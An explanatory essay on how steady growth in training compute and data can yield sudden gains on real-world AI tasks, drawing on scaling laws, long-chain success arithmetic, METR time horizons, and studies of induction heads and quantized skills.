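# How steady growth in compute and data could produce sudden gains on real-world tasks

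## What grows smoothly, what may jump, and how a jump is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers have made these models more capable largely by increasing the computing power (*compute*) and the amount of text used in training, and the number of adjustable values inside the model (*parameters*). All three have grown fairly steadily, and as they grew, the models' average prediction error fell along a smooth curve. Performance on particular tasks has improved less evenly. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, why it happens, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

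Growth in compute and data leads to practical value through several steps. More compute and data lower the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. As the loss falls, the model acquires skills, such as adding two numbers or tracking a variable through a program. Succeeding at a task usually takes several skills at once. Success at tasks brings practical value, though perhaps only past some threshold of reliability or cost. The curve is smooth and well measured at the first step but can bend at any later one, so people who disagree about whether AI progress is smooth or jumpy can both be right if they are describing different steps.

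### From compute to loss

*Pretraining* is the first and most general stage of training. The model works through a huge body of recorded text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and researchers report the average over many positions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured it in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An average loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%.

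A *base model* has had only pretraining. Commercial models usually get more training after that. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that OpenAI first trained to predict the next token in a document and then fine-tuned using human feedback. A *downstream task* is any task researchers test a model on other than the prediction it was trained for. A *real-world objective* is an outcome people want for its own sake, such as working software, a profitable shop or a finished experiment. An exam is a downstream task but hardly ever a real-world objective, and a model can do much better on exams than on real-world objectives. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and in the same abstract called it less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios.

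A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a smooth function of the inputs. With compute as the input, a common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

C is the compute used in training, and L(C) is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. As *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out, even a perfect language model would sometimes give the next token a probability below 1. The rest, aC^(−b), is the loss that more compute can still remove, which *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the reducible loss. The constant a is its size at one unit of compute, and the exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

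Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. The floor does not change. If, for illustration, the floor and the reducible loss were each 1.5 nats, the first tenfold increase in compute would lower the total loss only from 3.0 to about 2.84 nats.

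The value 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their compute exponent without a floor, so in their formula the 11% reduction applies to the whole loss. They wrote, however, that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Fits that include a floor give larger exponents for the part of the loss above it. For model size, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076, while the later fits in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) give about 0.34. The exponent therefore depends on what one varies and how one fits the curve, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

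A scaling law for loss can be very dependable within its range. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on code outside the training set, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### From loss to tasks

The next links are much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted performance against loss for 46 downstream tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 fall into five irregular groups, only one of which consists of "breakthrough" tasks, where performance stays low, climbs steeply and then levels off in an S-curve. On the rest, models got worse as the loss fell, got better and then worse, or had noisy results or no trend at all. Some of the irregularity comes from how people run the tests.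 On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one family of models had no visible trend because all its members had similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses.

Loss can still be a good guide to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have much the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. But even when performance is a function of loss, the curve can have a shape that nobody would guess from its early part. On a breakthrough task, the score barely changes for a long time as loss slowly falls, then improves a lot with a small further drop in loss.

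### Sizing a jump in years

The usual way to measure whether such a rise counts as a jump comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a paper by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. The paper defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate.

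*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) works through an example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

A real example is the 2007 jump in the ratings of the best chess programs, which AI Impacts first put at a bit over five years of earlier progress. Its later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, instead reports a jump of four years of progress in 2008, apparently the same event, and no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Part of the gain came from faster hardware, because the Swedish association that compiles the ratings had moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time that a strong new program arrived.

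AI Impacts excludes measures that go from zero to some positive number. Its example is the number of Xootr-brand scooters in the world, which was zero until the first day of production. At the earlier rate of zero scooters a year, the first one represented infinitely many years of progress. Every measure that rises from zero makes such a jump once, so counting these jumps would reveal little about how ongoing trends behave. The exclusion also covers a hard new AI test on which every earlier model scored zero. In such cases, AI Impacts looks for a broader measure that already has a history. If the new ability is important, something like the cost of getting a program written, by people or by machines, ought to jump as well.

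When AI Impacts first wrote about AGI, it had verified around five technological discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, and it called the base rate extremely low. In its finished investigation, it counted 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, from 63 separate events, across 38 trends that included building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the temperatures at which materials superconduct. Ten of the events produced a jump that was both large (at least a century of progress) and robust, meaning that the new point clearly broke away from a well-formed trend. One of the ten was the development of nuclear weapons, which represented roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The count of ten was unchanged in a March 2021 update.

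That works out to about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. Such jumps still accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously", though still not very common. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the investigators chose trends they suspected of having jumps. Only two of the trends concerned AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress.

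A rate of one large robust jump per thousand trend-years is low for any single measure but less so for a whole field. Someone who follows a hundred AI measures for ten years covers a thousand trend-years, and should expect to see about one such jump if AI behaves like the technologies in the sample. Because jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, a jump must be larger to reach the ten-year threshold when progress is already fast. If the best score on a test marked out of 100 has been rising by 20 points a year, an overnight leap from 0 to 100 would be surprising but would equal only five years of progress, which is below the threshold.

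### Sudden, fast or soon

*More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, a forum post on AI risk, distinguishes at least three ways people use the word. The first is a break in the trend, which is what AI Impacts measures. The second is a steep trend that continues as before, such as a quantity that doubles every six months and so grows about a thousandfold in five years. The third is a change that takes little calendar time, whatever the earlier trend was. The trend determines whether extrapolation would have given warning, but not how long people have to act on it. The 95-year discontinuity in the worked example could have built up over five years, which is long enough for people to notice and respond, while an unbroken but steep trend might leave them a few months.

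Distinguishing a discontinuity from steep growth requires a judgement about the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. The investigators had no full record for ships in general, so they compared it with British warships. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend in warship size. But warship size had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Discontinuities also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is some reason to expect faster progress afterward.

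### What the horizontal axis does

The same results can look sudden or gradual depending on the scale of the graph's horizontal axis. Scaling plots nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute, usually by ten. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that this makes the returns look better than they are, because a straight line on such a plot, like the one OpenAI published for its o1 model's mathematics scores, means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. The logarithmic axis also compresses everything that happens within one multiplication, so a gain spread over a large increase in compute can look sudden.

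Releases add to the effect. Suppose a developer releases a model after every tenfold increase in compute, and success on a task follows an S-curve. The figures below are invented, and the loss column uses b = 0.05.

| Compute (first model = 1) | Reducible loss (first model = 1.00) | Success at the task | Model released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | below 0.01% | yes |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.02% | yes |
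| 100 | 0.79 | 5% | yes |
| 200 | 0.77 | 24% | no |
| 400 | 0.74 | 64% | no |
| 700 | 0.72 | 88% | no |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 95% | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | over 99% | yes |

Anyone who sees only the released models sees 5% and then 95%. The loss falls by 11% at this step, as it does at every other, so the jump doesn't show up there. Between the two releases, though, the rise is gradual. From 100 to 400 units of compute, each extra 100 units adds about 20 percentage points, and towards 1,000 it adds only two or three. On a linear axis that ends at 1,000, the climb fills most of the width. If the axis extends to 10,000, the whole climb fits in the first tenth and looks abrupt again, so a linear axis isn't enough by itself to make the rise look gradual.

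Compute gaps between real models have been wider than tenfold. Forethought estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. People still argue over whether GPT-3's new abilities were a true leap. The forum post *Continuity Assumptions* says that the jump made by DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of date.

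Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer in the invented case who trained and tested intermediate models would see success rates of 24% after six months, 64% after a year and 95% after twenty months, a fast but continuous rise. If AI Impacts' measure is applied only to the released models, the result depends on which trend is extrapolated. The previous step added 5 points in twenty months, so on a straight line the next 90 points should take 30 years, and the new model is about 28 years early. On an exponential trend the new model is late, because the success rate grew about 250-fold in the previous step and only 19-fold in this one. A test with a few hundred questions would most likely have recorded the initial 0.02% as zero, and an exponential trend can't be fitted from zero.

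## Tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds

The last table used an invented S-curve, but a curve of that shape could have a simple cause. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the whole task, a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly increase how often the task succeeds.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Let q be the *per-step success rate*, the chance that a model gets one step of a task right, given that the earlier steps were right. A two-step task then succeeds with probability q × q, and a task of n steps with probability

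P = q^n

The formula assumes that q is the same at every step and that the model never repairs a mistake. Setting P to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length of task that the model finishes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln q

| Per-step success rate | Length finished half the time | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 steps | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
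| 0.99 | 69 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The models in the last two rows score 99% and 99.9% on ten steps, so a short test barely separates them. On a thousand steps, the first fails nearly two times in three and the second about one time in ten.

The success rate on the whole task, P, rises with the success rate per step, q, at a slope of nq^(n−1). For 100 steps, the slope is about 0.003 at q = 0.90, 37 at 0.99 and 91 at 0.999. Improving q from 0.90 to 0.91 raises P from 0.003% to 0.008%, a change too small to notice. Improving q from 0.99 to 1 raises P by 63 percentage points, from 37% to 100%.

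*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is, because the tasks a model can finish can keep getting longer even as the gains at each step shrink. A forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, uses the same argument to justify continuing to pay for larger training runs. Its author described the gain as exponential, and a commenter objected that for a fixed number of steps q^n is only a polynomial in q. The longest task a model can finish at a given success rate does grow faster than linearly, and the author agreed that this was the point.

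The slope suggests very rapid gains on long tasks, but q can only approach 1 slowly, so the error rate, 1 − q, is a more useful measure. When errors are rare, halving the error rate replaces P with roughly its square root. Successive halvings raise a success rate of 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. A longer task goes through the same sequence, only later. How suddenly success rises therefore depends on how fast errors fall. If they fell only as fast as the reducible loss does with an exponent of 0.05, each halving would take about a million times the compute, and the gain would be gradual. Steady growth in inputs can produce a sudden gain on a long task only if errors on the relevant steps fall much faster than the average loss.

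### Sudden abilities or a harsh score

Researchers first argued about this arithmetic when discussing reports that large models had suddenly acquired new abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes two indicators of this pattern that were proposed with BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. Linearity is roughly how steadily the score rises with scale, and breakthroughness is the extent to which models succeed only past a certain size.

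In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergence was a "mirage". According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), which disputes their claim, they argued that the jumps appear only under nonlinear or discontinuous scores, such as one that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The 2025 survey confirms that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps.

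Suppose that the correct answer to each question is ten tokens long, and that an answer counts only if it matches exactly. Four successive models get 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the tokens right. If errors are independent, their exact-match scores are 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. On a test of a hundred questions, the first model would more likely than not score zero, and the last would seem to have gained the ability suddenly. Scoring the same answers by the share of correct tokens would show a steady gain of ten percentage points per model.

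The change of score explains the shape of the curve, but whether the jump matters depends on whether partial success is useful to the people who want the output. Someone who asks for ten relevant articles and gets nine has most of what they wanted, so an exact-match score would show a jump that no user experiences. But a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless, so exact match is the accurate score for that task, and a smooth score that gives credit for the other nine digits is misleading.

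Many tasks fall in between. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, but a programmer who can find the line can fix it in a minute, so the nearly correct program's value depends on how much work it takes to check. Even when only complete success counts, the smooth score is worth recording because it can show improvement during the long stretch when the all-or-nothing score is stuck at zero.

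Some jumps would remain however performance was scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The 2025 survey lists other discontinuities that persist under continuous scores, including cases where training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two distinct groups. q^n doesn't explain these abrupt changes inside the network.

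### What happens over a long run

Most practical tasks require both planning and execution. Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires only execution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Because the words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, the model could fail only in execution.

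In the first experiment, each turn contained a single word, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The models came from two openly available families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All except the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 0.99 per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Falling to 50% in 15 turns corresponds to an average rate of about 0.955 per step, so the model's near-perfect accuracy on the first step did not reliably predict its accuracy on later ones. Larger models still lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

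Accuracy on individual turns fell as a run went on. This could have been because the context was getting longer or because it contained the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from pretraining on text prediction, because the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes includes more mistakes.

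In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone barely reduced accuracy over 100 turns, but accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors. Reasoning before answering removed this self-conditioning, at least in the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to "think" first. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made their outputs depend more on completing the task correctly and less on what was likely to come next, or removing the reasoning from earlier turns from the context may have helped. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not think first, though this only works when the old turns no longer matter. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results, since the checking used up space in the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

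The next test measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while still giving the correct total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, so the absolute numbers will have dated. Under q^n, finishing 120 steps 80% of the time requires a per-step success rate of about 0.998, and finishing 2,176 requires about 0.9999, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length.

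That conversion is rough, because a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel. A second version of the task, in which models multiplied a chain of small matrices, gave a similar pattern. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long practical work. They also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents (models that take actions in an environment) and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They warn that whether a step was correct on such tests is often a matter of opinion.

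### Weak steps, repairs and repeated attempts

Steps in a practical task are rarely equally hard. When they differ, the task's success rate is the product of the separate success rates rather than q^n, and one weak step can keep it low. If 99 steps each succeed with probability 0.999 and the remaining one with probability 0.05, the whole task succeeds 4.5% of the time. Raising the weak step to 0.90 increases the task's success rate to 82%, although the average success rate per step rises by less than one percentage point.

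A jump like that depends on one missing skill much more than on the length of the chain, so the task becomes feasible as suddenly or as gradually as the model acquires that skill. The example also shows that putting an average into the formula is risky. The average per-step rate before the improvement was about 0.99, from which q^n would predict that 35% of attempts succeed, nearly eight times the true figure. The prediction is too high because, for any given average, the finish rate is highest when every step has the same success rate.

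A model can also finish longer tasks by repairing its errors. If it notices and fixes a fraction r of them, the rate of errors that ruin the task falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − r) per step. With q at 0.99, fixing nine errors in ten raises the effective per-step success rate to 0.999, and the length of task the model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Learning to recover can therefore produce the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes. There is some evidence that models have been learning this. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures how capable AI systems are, read transcripts of 63 agent runs, 31 of them failures by a version of GPT-4. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. Recovery has limits, though, since a model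 that can rewrite a faulty function may still be unable to restore a deleted file.

Failures can also be linked across attempts. Imagine two models that each succeed on half of their attempts at a set of tasks. The first has an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. With four attempts at each task, the first model solves 94% of the tasks at least once but only 6% all four times. The second model solves 50% by either measure.

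Agents seem to behave more like the second model than like independent coin flips. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian on METR's data, where the same model often attempts the same task several times. In 83% of these sets of runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Many failures therefore probably recur because the task requires something the model cannot do, rather than because of random slips, and trying again won't help much. This makes it more plausible that progress on a set of long tasks comes partly from models gaining particular missing abilities, one after another, and not only from a general decline in random errors.

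### Reading a score on a 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated computer network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Testers can give a model partial credit by counting the steps it completes, or score it all-or-nothing by counting only finished attacks. The simple formula relates the two scores.

Suppose a model completes an average of 16 steps of a 32-step task, and each run ends at the first failure. If the model has probability q of succeeding at each step, the expected number of completed steps is q + q² + q³ + … + q^32. Setting this sum equal to 16 gives a q of about 0.953, so the model finishes the whole task in about 21% of its attempts (0.953^32). An average of 8 steps would imply a finish rate of about 2.5%, and an average of 24 about 56%. Raising the average from 8 steps to 16 therefore raises the finish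 rate by about 19 percentage points, while raising it from 16 to 24 adds about 35.

But an average of 16 steps is compatible with any finish rate from zero to 50%. The rate is zero if every run completes 16 steps and then stops at a seventeenth that the model cannot do, and 50% if half the runs fail at the first step and the rest finish. A rate well below 21% therefore suggests a bottleneck late in the chain, while a much higher one suggests that runs mostly fail early or not at all. The bottleneck matters most for sudden gains, because a new model that masters the one blocking step could go from no completed attacks to many.

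A handful of attempts is too few to tell which case applies. Even if the true finish rate were 21%, a model would still fail all ten of ten attempts about 9% of the time. Knowing where each run stopped would help more than the average, because runs that keep ending at the same step are strong evidence that the steps aren't equally difficult.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Few real tasks come with an agreed list of steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's researchers estimate this time for each task, have the model attempt the task, and fit a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the 50% time horizon was about an hour.

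Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is q^n with minutes in place of steps, and h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

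On this account, agents can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, for 90% about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, although he had not made a formal statistical comparison.

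In METR's data from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference within the margin of error. The half-life model accounts for the similar doubling times, because halving the failure rate per minute doubles every horizon. But the model predicts that 50% horizons are about three times as long as 80% horizons, while METR found they were four to six times as long.

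Even when the 50% horizon doubles at a steady pace, success on a particular task can rise substantially. With a doubling time of seven months, success on a task four times as long as the current 50% horizon would go from 6% to 84% in 28 months. If the doubling time were shorter, the rise would take proportionally less time.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's failure rate is constant. After a reanalysis of the data with a more flexible curve, he concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate falls as the task proceeds. If so, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

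Zhao argues that METR's curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose, for example, that half the tasks are easy, with the agent having a half-life of 240 minutes on them, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent completes 45% of hour-long tasks overall. If it had the same constant failure rate on all tasks, it would complete 20% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 36%. The agent seems to become more dependable as it goes along, even though its failure rate is constant on every task, because its successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy kind. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

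Repeated runs can help tell the two apart. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the chance of succeeding twice would be the square of the chance of succeeding once. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the closer the chance of succeeding twice gets to the chance of succeeding once. Zhao used the agreement between runs in METR's data to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, and found no model for which the evidence clearly showed a decline. For the five strongest models in the earlier of METR's two data releases, the evidence pointed towards a rising failure rate, as Sinha's self-conditioning would suggest. In the newer release, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks whose duration METR had measured by timing people rather than estimated.

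A rising rate could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and its results depend on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The paper gives good reason to doubt that agents become steadier during a task, but weaker evidence that they get worse. Someone would have to run the same task at several lengths to settle the matter.

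Current estimates of horizons at high success rates deserve little trust. METR's researchers said they could not confidently measure a 95% horizon with their limited set of tasks, and Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The tasks are also tidier than most work, since a computer can score all of them and they involve no other agents. METR's researchers noticed that models still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information.

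The 50% horizon is more robust, and it gives a rough estimate of how fast errors fall as compute grows. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but hardly in training method. They measured some horizons directly and inferred others from benchmark scores. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the horizon grew approximately as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.45 and some levelling off at the highest compute levels. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

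Under the half-life model, this means the failure rate per minute halves with every 4.6-fold increase in compute, so errors on these tasks seem to fall much faster than the average loss. The table applies the two models together to a task that starts out eight times as long as the 50% horizon.

| Training compute (first model = 1) | 50% horizon (first model = 1) | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
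| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 14% |
| 100 | 8.1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 65 | 92% |

If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods don't improve, raising the success rate from 0.4% to 50% would take a little over three years. It would take less time with better methods, and more if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon, provided that AI systems don't start to speed up research. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they expect a 50% horizon of one month in 2033, whereas extending the simple trend gives 2029. If success on a long task went from almost nothing to almost certain within a single tenfold increase in compute, this arithmetic would not be enough to explain it. The more likely cause would be that the model had just learned to do one step that had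 been blocking it.

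## Skills that a network learns abruptly

A model that suddenly gets past a blocking step may have been improving at that step for a long time, with each gain too small to change the outcome. Or its accuracy on the step may have risen from chance to nearly perfect during a short stretch of training. The arithmetic of long chains shows how gradual learning can look sudden, but not whether learning itself is ever sudden. To find out, researchers have tracked individual circuits and skills through training, mostly in small networks and often with measures that give partial credit.

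### A circuit that forms partway through training

The best-known example is the *induction head*. An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information to each position in a text from earlier positions it selects. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared a page ago and the text now reads "Mrs", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. Such heads contribute to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters.

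*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that induction heads form during a distinct window of training, and that in-context learning changes in the same window. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with this window, and small models went through the same transition when trained on a different dataset. The paper also compares the models' predictions for each token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The models became worse at predicting tokens where something new followed a repeated token, which is the mistake a copying circuit would make.

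*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a cleaner case, in which a small transformer learned to choose between two labels using examples in its context. For a while its accuracy stayed at about 50% and its loss at ln 2 (0.69 nats), as expected from random guessing. Then accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% and the loss fell almost to zero, just as induction heads formed in the network's second layer. The network also worked on examples and pairs of labels that were not in its training data. Scoring that gives no partial credit cannot explain this jump, because the loss reflects even small gains in the probability of the correct label.

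The circuit matters in bigger models too. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports the effects of removing the 1% or 3% of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads from large, widely used language models. It concludes that the models need these heads to pick up patterns from a few examples.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

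The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so a new circuit that greatly improves a few of them barely lowers it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that the smooth scaling law might consist entirely of such small, abrupt drops in loss.

They assume that predicting text draws on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. Continuing a numbered list might be one, and recalling a particular fact another. A model either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills help with far more predictions than others, and their frequencies follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, with the most common skill at k = 1, the share of predictions that need it is

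p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. The larger α is, the faster the frequencies fall. Common skills reduce the loss most, so a network learns them first, and a bigger network or a longer training run gets further down the list.

Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that lacking the skill always adds the same amount to the loss. After a model has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it still lacks. That sum is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, so the reducible loss falls as a power law in network size with the same exponent α.

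Training time works slightly differently, because rare skills come up less often. If a model must see a skill used a thousand times to learn it, a skill that helps with one prediction in a million takes a billion predictions to learn. When the training a skill needs is proportional to 1/p_k, the loss falls as a power law in the amount of training, with exponent α/(α+1).

The table shows this for α = 1, assuming that a missing skill adds one nat of loss whenever it is needed. A model with no skills has a reducible loss of 1 nat.

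| Rank of skill | Share of predictions that need it | Training needed to learn it (first skill = 1) | Reducible loss once learned (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 15% | 4 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 9 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 16 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 25 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 100 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.006% | 10,000 | 0.006 |

The first few drops would be visible on a graph of the loss. By the hundredth skill, the curve looks smooth because learning that skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00006 nats. Yet for about one prediction in 16,000, the loss falls by a full nat all at once. Real models have exponents much smaller than 1. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for model size in six models from the publicly available Pythia family. With that exponent, a model would have to learn over 4,000 times as many skills to halve its reducible loss.

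To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network received 100 binary digits and had to determine whether a particular three of them contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks ranged in width from 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell as a power law, while each puzzle went from unsolved to solved fairly abruptly, starting with the common ones. This demonstrates that many jumps can add up to a scaling law, but the researchers had given the data the structure that the theory requires, which ordinary text may not have.

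Michaud and colleagues found mixed evidence in language models. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. This is consistent with the theory if most predictions depend on many skills, each of which helps a little. The researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

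"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to count skills directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouping those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, but its uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the test could hardly distinguish the theory from its rivals.

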